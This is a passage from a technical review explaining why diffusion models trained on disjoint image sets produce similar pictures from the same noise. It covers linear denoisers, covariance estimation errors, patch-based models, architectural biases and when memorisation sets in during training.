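which is smallest when a = λ/(λ + σ²). At σ = 1, the denoiser keeps 96 per cent of what it finds along a component with variance 25, but only 1 per cent along a component with variance 0.01, where nearly everything it finds is noise.

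The images a linear denoiser generates depend on the training data only through its mean and covariance. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) illustrates this with two artificial two-dimensional datasets that have the same mean and covariance, but one has three clusters and the other has two. Linear denoisers trained on them generate the same bell-shaped cloud of points, with no separate clusters.

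The linear denoiser is also too simple to copy individual training images, unless there is only one, which is then the mean. In the earlier one-pixel example, the training sets {−1, 1} and {−0.6, 1.4} both have variance 1, and their means are 0 and 0.4. From a starting value of 0.3 at σ = 2, the exact minimisers end at the training examples 1 and −0.6, while the linear denoisers end at 0.13 and 0.36. The gap shrinks from 1.6 to 0.22, and the remaining gap is due entirely to the difference between the means.

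### From starting noise to finished picture

A deterministic sampler that uses the linear denoiser treats each component separately. A small step from σ to σ − δ reduces the distance c by δσc/(λ + σ²), which keeps the ratio c/√(λ + σ²) constant throughout the run. Sampling that begins with the noise image y_T at noise level σ_T therefore ends at

x₀ = μ + Σ^(1/2) (Σ + σ_T²I)^(−1/2) (y_T − μ)

Along each component, this map multiplies the starting value by √(λ/(λ + σ_T²)). The starting noise has standard deviation σ_T in every direction, so when σ_T is large, the result is close to √λ times a draw from a standard normal distribution. As Wang and Vastola (2024) describe in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, the sampler's output therefore depends on how the starting noise lines up with the components of the data.

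Trained networks behave in a similar way. Wang and colleagues took a UNet trained on faces and changed its starting noise. Weakening the noise along the 50 components with the most variance produced a clean face on a grey background, and strengthening it along the same components produced visible flaws. Changing it along the 200 components with the least variance made almost no difference. Wang and Vastola (2025), in *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models*, point out that reversing the sign of the starting noise tends to reverse features of the picture, such as a face's apparent sex and skin colour, which also fits the formula.

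The map depends on the training images only through μ and Σ, which are averages over many images and so change little from one large split to another. If positions along a component are normally distributed, 30,000 images are enough to estimate their standard deviation to within about 0.4 per cent. Two splits of that size would produce pictures that differ along that component by about 0.6 per cent. Even with 1,000 images each, the difference would be about 3 per cent.

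Wang and colleagues compared this prediction with the networks from their cross-split test, two UNets and two transformers trained on FFHQ faces at 32×32 pixels, with 30,000 images per split. They computed the mean and covariance of each split and applied the formula to the same noise samples they had given the networks. The linear predictions from the two splits were nearly identical and resembled the faces the networks had generated. At 64×64 pixels, the linear predictions looked noticeably worse, especially around edges.

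The outputs' resemblance to the linear prediction does not show that the shared mean and covariance cause the agreement. If they do, one might expect the outputs closest to the prediction to agree best across splits. Wang and colleagues found only a weak link of this kind, with a correlation of 0.244, so closeness to the prediction accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in agreement from one noise to the next. Even this link may arise because squared error tends to be lower for low-contrast pictures on both measures. The weak correlation doesn't refute the explanation, however, because if the shared statistics helped equally with every noise, they would raise agreement throughout without producing any correlation.

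### How nearly linear are trained denoisers?

Wang and Vastola measured the resemblance more directly in 2024, using three networks released by Karras and colleagues, trained on CIFAR-10, FFHQ and animal faces. They fed each network pure noise of various strengths and compared its score with the linear denoiser's. At nearly all noise levels above σ = 1.08, the squared difference was less than 1 per cent of the squared length of the network's score.

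This figure is less impressive at high noise than it sounds, because most of the score is then the noise in the image, rescaled. For photographs whose pixels have a standard deviation of 0.5, a denoiser that always returned the average picture would match the ideal score to within about 1 per cent at σ = 5. At σ = 1.08, the same denoiser could be off by as much as 21 per cent, so the covariance matters there.

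Wang and Vastola also followed complete sampling runs. The linear formula's path stayed close to the network's from σ = 80 down to about 1.9 for CIFAR-10 and about 4.4 for the human and animal faces. The exact minimiser's path was slightly closer at first, but it diverged earlier and much further. The linear formula's final images had much the same colours, backgrounds, layout and shading as the network's, but they reproduced edges and textures poorly.

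They then used the formula to replace the first part of sampling. On CIFAR-10, jumping from σ = 80 to σ = 12.9 cut the number of network evaluations from 35 to 25. The Fréchet Inception Distance, for which lower is better, was 1.93 with the jump and 1.96 without it. Over that range, a formula based on the mean and covariance can therefore replace the network, so two networks trained on large disjoint splits should reach nearly the same partly denoised image from the same noise.

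Li, Dai and Qu (2024), in *Understanding Generalizability of Diffusion Models Requires Rethinking the Hidden Gaussian Structure*, tested how linear the networks are. They mixed two noisy images, denoised the mixture, and compared the result with the same mixture of the two denoised images. For networks that did not copy training images, the cosine similarity was above 0.96. It rose as the training set grew and the networks went from copying to generating new images. The measure is lenient, because a denoiser that always returned the same picture would score 1, but a version based on squared error showed the same trend.

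Li and colleagues also fitted a linear function to each network's outputs. For networks that generalise, this function was almost the same as the linear denoiser computed from the training data. They interpret this as an inductive bias towards the mean and covariance, but a perfect denoiser would show the same match, however non-linear it was. The perfect denoiser E[x|y] differs from the clean image x by an error that is uncorrelated with every function of the noisy image y. The linear function of y that best fits E[x|y] is therefore also the one that best fits x, which is the linear denoiser.

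The distance between a network and its linear fit is better evidence. Li and colleagues found that this distance was small for σ above 20 and below about 0.1, and much larger in between, where most of the recognisable content appears. They add that the match at low noise is not evidence about covariance, since both denoisers return their input almost unchanged. In the middle range, the network's outputs moved closer to those of the linear denoiser as the training set grew from 68 to 70,000 images.

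### What too little data does to a linear denoiser

The estimate of 0.6 per cent was for a single component fixed in advance. The components themselves must also be estimated from each split, which is much harder. For colour images of 32×32 pixels, d is 3,072 and the covariance has about 4.7 million separate entries, all of which must be estimated from the same 30,000 images.

Errors in those entries make the denoiser keep too little on average. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and the number of images equals the number of pixel values. The variances computed from the sample then range from about 0 to about 4. In a direction with computed variance λ, the denoiser keeps a share λ/(λ + σ²), which rises steeply when λ is small and flattens when λ is large. Underestimating a variance therefore lowers the share more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it, so the errors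 do not cancel out.

Wang and colleagues quantify this with random matrix theory, the study of large matrices with random entries. They ignore errors in the mean and consider only those in the covariance. Averaged over all the training sets that could have been drawn, the linear denoiser is approximately

μ + Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹(y − μ)

where Σ is now the true covariance. This is the ideal linear denoiser with the noise variance σ² replaced by a larger number κ. Having too few images has the same average effect as expecting more noise than there is. The value of κ comes from the equation

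κ − σ² = (d/N) · κ · tr[Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹]

in which tr is the normalised trace, the average of λ/(λ + κ) over all d components. Multiplying this average by d gives a number m, which is roughly how many components stand out from the noise. The equation then becomes

κ = σ² / (1 − m/N)

If m is 1 per cent of the number of images, N, then κ is about 1 per cent larger than σ². As m approaches N, κ can become many times larger than σ².

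When every component has variance 1, the trace is 1/(1 + κ) and the equation is a quadratic. With σ² = 0.1 and d/N = 1, it reduces to κ² − 0.1κ − 0.1 = 0, so κ is 0.37. The denoiser multiplies a signal by 1/(1 + κ).

| d/N | κ | Factor applied to the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unlimited data) | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 3.13 | 0.24 |

In the last row, each image has four times as many pixel values as there are images. The images therefore span at most a quarter of all directions, and the denoiser removes everything outside that span. For 32×32 colour images, the ratio of pixel values per image to number of images is about 0.1 with 30,000 images and about 1 with 3,000. For 64×64 colour images, it is about 4 with 3,000 images.

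Limited data affects photographs less than the table suggests, because most of their variance lies along relatively few components. With σ² = 0.1 and κ = 0.37 as before, a component with variance 10 keeps 96 per cent of its signal instead of 99 per cent. One with variance 0.19 keeps 34 per cent instead of 66 per cent, the largest loss for any component. One with variance 0.001 loses nearly everything in either case. Limited data therefore leaves the broad layout almost intact and mainly removes weaker features that the denoiser could have recovered with more images.

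The generated images also have too little variance, because the map from noise to image uses the square root of the covariance. If the true variance is 1 and a training set is equally likely to give an estimate of 0.5 or 1.5, the estimates average 1, but their square roots average only 0.97. Generated faces therefore lie too close to the average face, especially in their finer features.

### Where two linear denoisers disagree

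So far κ describes only the average over training sets. Cross-split agreement depends on how much the denoiser varies around that average. Let v be a direction of length 1 in the space of images. Wang and colleagues find that the variance of the denoised image along v, for a given noisy input y, is approximately

κ²/(N − m₂) × vᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²v × (y − μ)ᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²(y − μ)

where m₂ is the sum of (λ/(λ + κ))² over all components. The expected squared difference between two denoisers trained on separate splits is twice this variance. The three factors depend on the amount of data, the direction and the input.

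Along a principal component, the direction factor is λ/(λ + κ)², which peaks when λ equals κ. Both denoisers keep nearly all of the signal when λ is much larger than κ, and remove nearly all of it when λ is much smaller. They differ most where signal and noise are about equally strong, because a small error in the estimated variance then changes how much of the signal a denoiser keeps. For faces, they differ most in broad shading at high noise and in fine highlights at low noise.

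The input factor is larger for noisy images that lie far from the mean along high-variance components. An unusually lit face, for example, would tend to cause more disagreement than a typical one. For 32×32 faces at σ = 1, with 1,000 training images, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.94 with the measured differences between pairs of linear denoisers.

With plenty of data, the remaining factor makes the variance fall in proportion to 1/N. The variance can fall much faster when N is close to the number of pixel values, d. In the case from the table, with σ² = 0.1 and all variances equal to 1, the squared difference between two denoisers is about 0.18 per pixel at d/N = 1, while the best possible denoiser has an error of 0.09. At d/N = 0.1 the difference is 0.002, so using ten times as many images reduces it by a factor of nearly 100.

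The formula also explains why models need more images to agree on fine detail. With fewer images than pixel values, κ falls to a minimum that depends on N, rather than to zero, as the noise disappears. The denoiser treats components with variances well below this minimum as noise, even in a nearly clean image. Adding images lowers the minimum, so the denoiser picks up components in order of decreasing variance, from broad layout to fine texture. Disagreement along a component begins to fall only once there is enough data for the denoiser to pick it up. Wang and colleagues' calculations for finished images show this pattern. The difference between splits is largest along the highest-variance components, but it starts to fall there with small training sets, while along the lowest-variance components it stays level until the sets are much larger.

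### Do deep networks follow the theory?

Wang and colleagues tested these predictions on the UNets and transformers they had trained on splits of 300 to 30,000 images. Networks trained on 1,000 faces or fewer copied their training images, so a theory of linear denoisers does not cover them.

With 3,000 training images of 64×64 pixels, copying was no longer detectable, but the generated faces were too close to the average face and had smoother textures and backgrounds. Their variance was too low along the middle and lower components, and this shortfall disappeared at about 30,000 images. These results match the predicted shrinkage, but many methods that prevent overfitting pull their estimates towards the average, so the prediction is not very specific.

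The theory also predicts which starting noises will cause the most disagreement. It needs only the covariance of the faces and the number of training images, not the network or the particular splits. Wang and colleagues ranked 1,000 noises by predicted disagreement and by the actual difference between the images from two UNets, each trained on 30,000 faces. The rank correlation was 0.33, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation disappeared when they mismatched the noises, and dropped sharply for networks that copied their training images.

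A rank correlation does not measure the size of the disagreement, which was much larger than the theory predicts. Errors in the estimated covariance can therefore explain only a small part of the difference between two trained networks. Wang and colleagues attribute the rest to the networks' non-linear behaviour. Some of it may also come from differences between training runs, such as the random initial weights.

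As the splits grew, disagreement fell mostly along the highest-variance components, in line with the theory. Along the middle and lower components, it stayed about the same or rose. It probably rose because networks trained on the smaller splits generated images with too little variance along these components. Those images had little fine detail, so they could not differ much in it.

### Splits with different statistics

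If shared statistics produce the agreement, giving the two splits different statistics should reduce it. To test this, Wang and colleagues sorted 32×32 faces by their position along the second principal component. They took 3,000 images from each end and 3,000 from the middle. They also made a split with half its images from each end, which increases the variance along that component without moving the mean to either side. Two random splits of the same size served as controls.

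Given the same noise, networks trained on the sorted splits agreed less than those trained on the random splits, and the differences were particularly visible between the two ends. This was true of UNets and transformers, and of UNets trained on 10,000 images per split.

The experiment shows that agreement depends on what the splits have in common, but it cannot separate the effect of the mean and covariance from that of other shared properties. Faces from opposite ends of a component come from different distributions, so two networks that had each learned their own distribution perfectly would also disagree. A more informative experiment would train networks on two sets of pictures with the same mean and covariance but different content. If the networks still made similar pictures from the same noise, the shared mean and covariance would be enough to produce the agreement.

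Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 produce similar images from the same noise. Both datasets consist of small colour photographs of everyday things, which probably have similar means and covariances whatever they show. This would explain some of the similarity between the models' outputs, but the datasets also have much else in common, including the kinds of edges and textures in photographs.

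### What the mean and covariance leave unexplained

The linear explanation predicts agreement even in cases where trained networks disagree. Li and colleagues computed linear denoisers from 1,094 faces and from 35,000, and the two produced nearly identical pictures. A few hundred faces may be enough to fix the statistics that matter. But when they trained two large networks on disjoint sets of 1,094 faces, each network copied its own training images, so their outputs differed. With 35,000 faces each, the same kind of network produced matching pictures that resembled the linear ones. The smaller sets already had nearly the same mean and covariance, so shared statistics are not enough to produce agreement while the networks can still copy. A much smaller network, with about 250,000 parameters instead of 64 million, generalised from the same 1,094 faces, though with lower image quality.

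The linear explanation also cannot account for most of the original face experiment. Kadkhodaie and colleagues started sampling at σ = 1 with pixel values between 0 and 1, which is equivalent to σ = 2 on the −1 to 1 scale used by the models that Wang and Vastola studied. In those models, the linear path for faces had already separated from the network's path at about σ = 4.4. The comparison is rough because the images differ in size and colour, but it suggests that the linear denoiser already approximated the network poorly when sampling began.

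At lower noise, Wang and Vastola found that a mixture of many bell-shaped clusters described the networks' scores better than a single mean and covariance. The fit for CIFAR-10 improved up to about 100 clusters, then worsened as the clusters approached individual training images. The networks had therefore learned structure finer than the covariance but coarser than individual images. Maillard and Goldt note that good generative models capture relationships among more than two pixels at once, which a covariance cannot represent. Two networks that draw the same eyes and hairline must also agree on this finer structure.

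Li and colleagues conclude that the mean and covariance only partly explain generalisation, and leave open why training brings a non-linear network so close to a linear solution. Wang and Vastola wrote in 2025 that newer theories predict the generated images better than theirs. Those theories start from the constraints that a convolutional architecture places on the denoiser, such as computing each output pixel only from nearby input pixels.

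## What does the network's design contribute?

Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces agree on sharp outlines and fine features that the mean and covariance cannot explain. This agreement could come from the network's design, or it could come from the data, since two halves of a collection have much more in common than their covariance.

### Directions that follow the image

Close to any one noisy image y, a trained denoiser acts like a matrix. This matrix, the Jacobian ∇f(y), records how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes slightly. Kadkhodaie and colleagues used networks without additive constants, for which the Jacobian also gives the output itself:

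f(y) = ∇f(y) y = Σₖ λₖ(y) ⟨y, eₖ(y)⟩ eₖ(y)

The eₖ are perpendicular directions in the space of images, ⟨y, eₖ⟩ is the amount of y along eₖ, and λₖ is the share of that amount that the denoiser keeps. The second equality requires a symmetric Jacobian, and the Jacobians of trained networks are approximately symmetric.

The linear denoiser has the same form, but its directions are the principal components of the data, which are the same for every image. In a trained network, both the directions and the shares depend on the image.

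The Jacobian of the best possible denoiser is the covariance of the clean images that could have produced y, divided by σ², so the denoiser keeps the directions along which the clean image is still uncertain. This holds for the one-pixel training set of −1 and 1, where the denoiser tanh(y/σ²) has slope (1 − tanh²(y/σ²))/σ² and the numerator is the variance of a value that is −1 or 1 with mean tanh(y/σ²). The total squared error of the best denoiser is σ² times the average sum of the shares, so a low error means keeping few directions.

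Kadkhodaie and colleagues computed the directions for an unseen face with noise of σ = 0.15. The directions looked like ripples, some running along contours and others filling smooth regions. The ripples were finer where the network kept a smaller share of the direction. Nearly all of the clean face lay along the few directions that the network kept. The researchers call such a set of directions a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis.

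A preference for ripples could explain low model variance. If any direction were allowed, the ideal first one would be the clean image itself, but a denoiser cannot determine that from the noisy image and might instead fit the noise or a training image. Choosing from a limited family of directions makes this less likely. Earlier mathematical results show that if the number of candidate directions grows only as a power of the number of pixels, then as the noise decreases, the error from choosing among them using the noisy image falls as fast as it would using the clean image.

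### Contours, disks and shuffled pixels

Ripples in a network trained on faces could appear because denoising faces requires them. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore trained networks on artificial images for which they knew, at least approximately, what the best denoiser does.

One test used images made of smooth regions separated by smooth contours, with a number α setting the degree of smoothness. Ripples that bend to follow the contours are nearly optimal for such images. When an image is written in terms of these ripples, its kth largest squared coefficient falls as k^−(α+1), so about σ^(−2/(α+1)) coefficients stand out from noise of variance σ². Each one kept adds an error of σ², so the total error is proportional to (σ²)^(α/(α+1)). Cutting the noise variance to a tenth should therefore reduce the error by a factor of about 4.6 when α = 2 and 6.3 when α = 4.

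UNets trained on 100,000 of these images closely matched the predicted rates, and so did the smaller BF-CNN network. Their directions were ripples along the contours and inside the regions. So the networks do well when ripples are the right directions, but a network with no built-in preference for ripples could also have learned them from the images.

The disk test removes that ambiguity. Each image showed a disk on a plain background and varied in only five ways: the disk's two position coordinates, its size, its brightness and the background's brightness. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps only the five directions in which the image can change, which leaves a total error of about 5σ² out of the 6,400σ² of noise in an 80×80 image. The trained network kept those five directions but also kept ripples along the disk's edge and across the background. It kept more of these ripples as the noise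 decreased, so its error fell more slowly than the best denoiser's. Sine waves that varied only in phase and strength gave a similar result.

The disk images do not require these extra ripples, so the ripples are good evidence of an inductive bias. Training gives little weight to low noise levels, which may partly explain why the network left so much noise in, but it would not explain why the remaining noise looked like ripples.

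For the third test, Kadkhodaie and colleagues applied the same random shuffle to the pixels of each of 100,000 faces. In principle this makes denoising no harder, because a denoiser could unshuffle the pixels, remove the noise and shuffle them again. But the network trained on shuffled faces did much worse than one trained on ordinary faces, and its error fell more slowly as the noise decreased.

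The covariance does not easily explain this result. Rearranging the pixels only reorders the rows and columns of the covariance matrix, so the linear denoiser's error does not change. The exact minimiser's error does not change either, because the distances between images stay the same. The difference must therefore come from the network and its training. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues put the pixels back in order, the directions still followed the face, though less precisely, so the network had partly learned which pixels belonged together.

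Kadkhodaie and colleagues do not formally define their family of ripples. They suggest that the ripples come from convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position, and that the network's non-linear steps adapt the ripples to contours. Their account therefore describes a preference but does not predict which face a given noise will produce.

Some adaptation to the shape of the data may need no particular architecture. *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, by Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues, studies what happens when a network learns a smoothed version of the exact minimiser's score. Suppose the training points are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The score's second coordinate is −y₂/σ² whichever training point is closer. Averaging this linear function over a symmetric neighbourhood leaves it unchanged, so the sampler still ends on the line through the two points. Averaging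 the first coordinate over a wide enough neighbourhood can make the sampler end between the two points.

Farghly and colleagues prove that this holds exactly for flat surfaces and approximately for curved ones, if the smoothing is narrow compared with the curvature. But different kinds of smoothing led to samples on different curves through the same training points. The network's design could still matter by determining the kind of smoothing.

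### New images from training patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, derive specific images from two properties of convolutional networks, locality and equivariance. Locality means that each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. Equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

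They then find the denoiser with the lowest training loss among those that have both properties. Let patch(y, p) be the part of image y around pixel p. The denoised value at p is

f(y)[p] = Σᵢ Σ_q w(i, q) xᵢ[q], with w(i, q) ∝ exp(−‖patch(y, p) − patch(xᵢ, q)‖² / 2σ²)

The weights add up to 1. The formula resembles the one for the exact minimiser, but it compares patches instead of whole images, and each output pixel has its own weights. The eye region of a picture can therefore move towards one training image while the background moves towards another. If the denoiser is local but not equivariant, it compares only patches in the same position (q = p). If it is equivariant but not local, it can produce only shifted copies of whole training images.

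With a training set of one black image and one white image, the exact minimiser can generate only those two. A patch model with 3×3 patches can generate any black-and-white image in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. If the edges wrap around, this includes every 32×32 image made of 16 vertical bands, each two pixels wide and either black or white. The patch model can therefore generate at least 65,536 images of this size.

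Real networks use larger patches at high noise than at low noise. Kamb and Ganguli set the patch sizes by comparison with trained networks, then ran the patch model and the network from the same starting noise and compared the outputs using r², which is 1 for a perfect match. For small UNets and ResNets (another convolutional design) without attention, the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96 on handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and faces. The patch model also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Its patches are only about five pixels wide late in sampling, so nothing coordinates the number of legs across the picture.

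On faces, the version that compares patches in the same position described the UNet better, while the version that treats positions alike better described the ResNet. The UNet's receptive field covers the whole image, so the network can use the borders to determine each pixel's position. The ResNet's receptive field is at most 17×17 pixels of a 32×32 image, which is too small to reach the borders from the centre.

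The patch model was less accurate for a UNet with attention layers, which combine information from distant parts of the image. The patch model's median r² on CIFAR-10 was about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact minimiser. In many cases, the network produced a recognisable object where the patch model produced a jumble.

Networks trained on disjoint splits may also agree partly because the splits, though they share no photographs, contain many similar small patches of skin, hair and sky. A 5×5 colour patch has 75 values, compared with 3,072 for a whole CIFAR-10 image, and 50,000 images contain about 51 million patches if every position counts. When the exact minimiser collapses onto a training image depends on the ratio of the logarithm of the number of examples to the number of values in each, which rises from 0.0035 for whole images to about 0.24 for patches.

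### Does the locality come from the data?

Transformers are built around attention rather than convolution, yet they can generate images similar to those of UNets trained on a disjoint split when both start from the same noise. Convolution therefore cannot explain the similarity. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that the cause is the correlation between pixels in the training images.

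They measured how strongly an output pixel depends on each input pixel, which is one row of the Jacobian. On CIFAR-10, a UNet and a transformer had similar patterns of dependence, and both resembled the linear denoiser's. Nearby pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so the linear denoiser relies mostly on neighbours. At lower noise it relies on fewer of them, because the pixel's own value is already a good estimate. On centred faces, the patterns were more complex than simple locality and differed from one output pixel to another, consistent with correlations such as those between the two eyes.

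Lukoianov and colleagues also changed the correlations between pixels directly by adding a faint letter W in a random colour to every CIFAR-10 image, then trained a new UNet. The random colours averaged out, so the mean image stayed the same, but pixels anywhere on the W now varied together. When the noise was weak compared with the added signal, a W appeared in the network's pattern of dependence, so the convolutional design had not prevented the network from using distant pixels.

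They then built a patch model that takes the shape of each patch from the linear denoiser instead of measuring it in a trained network. For several models, the table gives the average r² between the model's outputs and those of a trained UNet given the same starting noise.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | Faces | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Patch model of Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
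| Linear denoiser | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Patch model of Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second UNet with different initial weights | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Kamb and Ganguli's patch model did much worse here than in their own tests, but the numbers are not directly comparable because the two groups trained different networks, and one reports averages while the other reports medians. In this table, combining patches with the data's correlations works better than using either alone. The best formula is still far from matching the UNet on digits, although a second UNet matches the first almost perfectly.

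One likely reason is that the new model's patch shapes are the same for every image at a given noise level, so they cannot bend around a particular contour the way the directions of Kadkhodaie and colleagues do. Lukoianov and colleagues acknowledge the fixed shapes and the reliance on correlations between pairs of pixels as limitations.

Lukoianov and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the "primary role" of network architectures is to capture locality already present in the data. This conclusion fits the agreement between UNets and transformers better than an explanation based on convolution does. But the results on shuffled faces contradict the stronger claim that design hardly matters, because shuffling keeps every correlation and the network still performs worse. The W test is less demanding, since it adds one pattern and leaves neighbouring pixels in place.

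*Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* gives more evidence that design matters. It trained several UNets on the same 1,000 faces and gave them the same starting noise. The standard version, which shrinks the image in three steps, made fairly realistic new faces. A version with four steps mostly copied training images, and one with two made distorted faces. Using fewer internal channels blurred the faces. Joining opposite edges of the image removes the borders as landmarks, and the network then placed features without regard to where they belong.

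The last two changes did not affect how much of the image each output pixel could depend on, so locality alone cannot explain the results. The data cannot explain them either, because every network was trained on the same 1,000 faces. However, with so few images, networks of different capacity may be at different stages between copying and generalising. The UNets and transformers of Wang and colleagues produced similar pictures when trained on 30,000 faces per split, so design may matter most when data are scarce.

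The same paper offers a way to connect these explanations. Restricting a denoiser also restricts which properties of the training data can affect it. A linear denoiser depends only on the mean and covariance, one made of polynomials of degree k only on averages of products of up to 2k pixel values, and a local one only on the distribution of patches. Two large splits will give nearly the same denoiser if the relevant properties are nearly the same in both. Whether that denoiser makes good pictures depends on whether those properties capture what matters about the images.

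### How large a patch can the data support?

Hunt and colleagues developed the patch idea into a theory of when copying begins. In their Bayesian information-restricted diffusion models, each output pixel depends on a limited observation of the noisy image, such as a patch. The model calculates how likely each training image is to have produced that observation, then averages the training images' values at that pixel, weighted by those probabilities. This gives the exact minimiser when the observation is the whole image, and one of Kamb and Ganguli's patch models when it is a patch.

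Before the observation, all N training images are equally likely, which is an uncertainty of ln N. The observation reduces this by the mutual information I, a measure of how much it reveals about the clean image. Hunt and colleagues prove that, for large training sets and observations with many values, the remaining uncertainty is

ln N − I if I is less than ln N, and 0 otherwise

When I exceeds ln N, only one training image remains plausible and the model copies it. When I is below ln N, the model averages several images, which Hunt and colleagues call generalisation.

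For pixels that vary independently with standard deviation s, a patch with n values provides I = (n/2) ln(1 + s²/σ²). Setting this equal to ln N gives the largest patch that avoids copying:

n = 2 ln N / ln(1 + s²/σ²)

| Noise level σ | Width of largest square patch, N = 10,000 | Width of largest square patch, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3s | 13.2 pixels | 14.8 pixels |
| s | 5.2 pixels | 5.8 pixels |
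| 0.3s | 2.7 pixels | 3.0 pixels |

The patch has to shrink as the noise falls, because each pixel then carries more information about the image it came from. Ten times as much data allows only a slightly wider patch. If the patch covers the whole image, the formula gives the noise level at which Biroli and colleagues found that the exact minimiser collapses. In photographs, neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so larger patches are safe.

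A patch can also be too small, leaving out context that would help remove the noise. In one demonstration at σ = 1, patches 7 pixels wide worked best. Patches 5 pixels wide did equally poorly on training and test images, while patches 15 pixels wide restored a training image perfectly but failed on a test image. The best patch size is usually close to the largest that avoids copying.

Avoiding copying in this sense does not guarantee that models trained on different splits will agree. Of N training images, roughly N × exp(−I) still contribute, where I is the information in the observation, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With N = 10,000, an observation carrying 5 nats leaves about 67 images, and their average should be fairly stable from one split to another. An observation carrying 8.5 nats leaves about two. This is still generalisation under the theory, but the result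 would depend heavily on which images were in the split.

The theory also suggests why large photographs may not need exponentially more data. For a linear denoiser, the useful patch width depends on how image variance is divided between coarse and fine patterns. If photographs looked statistically the same at every scale, the useful width and the largest safe width would both grow in proportion to σ. A fixed number of training images would then be enough for photographs of any size.

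Real photographs depart slightly from this rule, by an exponent ε that is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. The logarithm of the number of images needed then grows as the image width to the power ε. If 10,000 images were just enough at a width of 32 pixels, a width of 1,024 would take about 450,000 images at ε = 0.1 but about 200 billion at ε = 0.3. Hunt and colleagues saw little sign of such growth in their experiments, though they did not test very large images.

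To compare the theory with networks, they trained UNets and transformers, both with attention, on disjoint sets of 10,000 images from each of four collections: faces, CIFAR-10, clothing and handwritten digits. They also built a patch model from each set, choosing the patch sizes that worked best on about 2,000 held-out images. Unlike Kamb and Ganguli, they did not adjust the patches to match the trained networks.

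Given the same noise, the two UNets, two transformers and two patch models made very similar images. After 30 passes through the data, the median r² between the networks and the patch models trained on the same images was between 0.85 and 0.94. The match weakened with further training.

On digits, the medians were 0.85 for UNets and 0.90 for transformers, whereas the linear denoiser averaged 0.47 in the test by Lukoianov and colleagues. The networks and scoring differ, but a gap this large suggests that the patch models capture shared structure that the covariance does not capture.

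Hunt and colleagues assume that the model uses only a patch of the image, and calculate what follows. Their theory therefore does not explain why a transformer, which could use the whole image, behaves as though it had only a patch. They say their models also cannot represent other biases from architecture or training, such as one towards linear denoisers.

### Where the explanations meet, and how to separate them

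Ripples and patches can both describe the same denoiser. For example, a blur that replaces each pixel in a row with the average of itself and its two neighbours is local, because each output depends on only three inputs. But if the ends of the row are joined, the patterns that this blur scales without changing their shape are sine waves spanning the whole row. Kadkhodaie and colleagues studied such patterns, while Lukoianov and colleagues studied which inputs affect each output.

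Correlations can also guide the choice of patches. For faces, clothing and digits, Hunt and colleagues used the linear denoiser to rank the pixels most useful for each output, then used held-out images to decide how many to include. The covariance indicates which pixels to use, and the amount of data limits how many the model can use without copying.

The explanations differ on why networks adopt these restrictions. Comparing UNets with transformers cannot settle the question, because standard image transformers also group neighbouring pixels, by dividing each image into square patches. Hunt and colleagues' transformers even have convolutional layers at the input and output.

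Training two networks on shuffled faces would be a better test than training one. Researchers would rearrange the pixels of every image in two disjoint splits in the same way, train a UNet on each split, and give both networks the same noise. They would then put the generated pixels back in order and compare the pictures with those from UNets trained on ordinary faces. Repeating this for several training-set sizes would show whether shuffling changes how much data is needed before the two networks' outputs agree.

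If the data's correlations are enough, shuffling the pixels should not change the threshold. Linear denoisers, and patch models that take their shapes from the covariance, would make exactly the same faces as before if the starting noise were shuffled too. If the UNets' bias towards neighbouring pixels matters, they should need more images to agree. A fully connected network would serve as a control, since shuffling should not affect a network in which every input can affect every output and no pixels count as neighbours.

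The comparison would need to measure picture quality as well as agreement. If the UNets trained on shuffled faces agreed just as readily but made worse pictures, the network's design would explain the quality of the faces but not the agreement between them.

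## How does the agreement change during training, and does it rule out copying?

A network that ends up copying its training images can first spend a long time generating new images. During that time, two networks trained on disjoint splits may produce nearly the same images, even if the splits are small. Memorisation therefore depends on the length of training as well as the number of training images, N.

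### New images first, copies later

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained UNets on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale CelebA faces of 32×32 pixels. At 40 points during each run, they generated 10,000 images, scored their quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance and counted copies using Yoon and colleagues' one-third rule.

Their main network had 4 million parameters. Its images stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of training set size. Copies appeared later, after about 300 steps per training image, or about 307,000 steps for 1,024 faces. The network trained on 1,024 faces produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47 per cent of its outputs were copies at 1.62 million steps.

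The two times coincide when N is about 330. With fewer images, a network starts copying before its pictures reach their best quality. With more, it goes through a period when its pictures are both good and new, and this period lengthens as N grows. By the same rule, a network trained on 32,768 faces would start copying at nearly 10 million steps.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained much larger networks, with about 500 million parameters, on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. The time at which copying began was again roughly proportional to N. When training ended after 262,144 steps, copies made up 1 per cent of the outputs for the largest set and 100 per cent for the smaller ones. The best moment to stop was just as copying began, when the model trained on 16,384 images had its best quality score and produced no copies. Favero and colleagues also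 found the same proportionality in a diffusion model for text, and in Stable Diffusion after further training on a small set of images.

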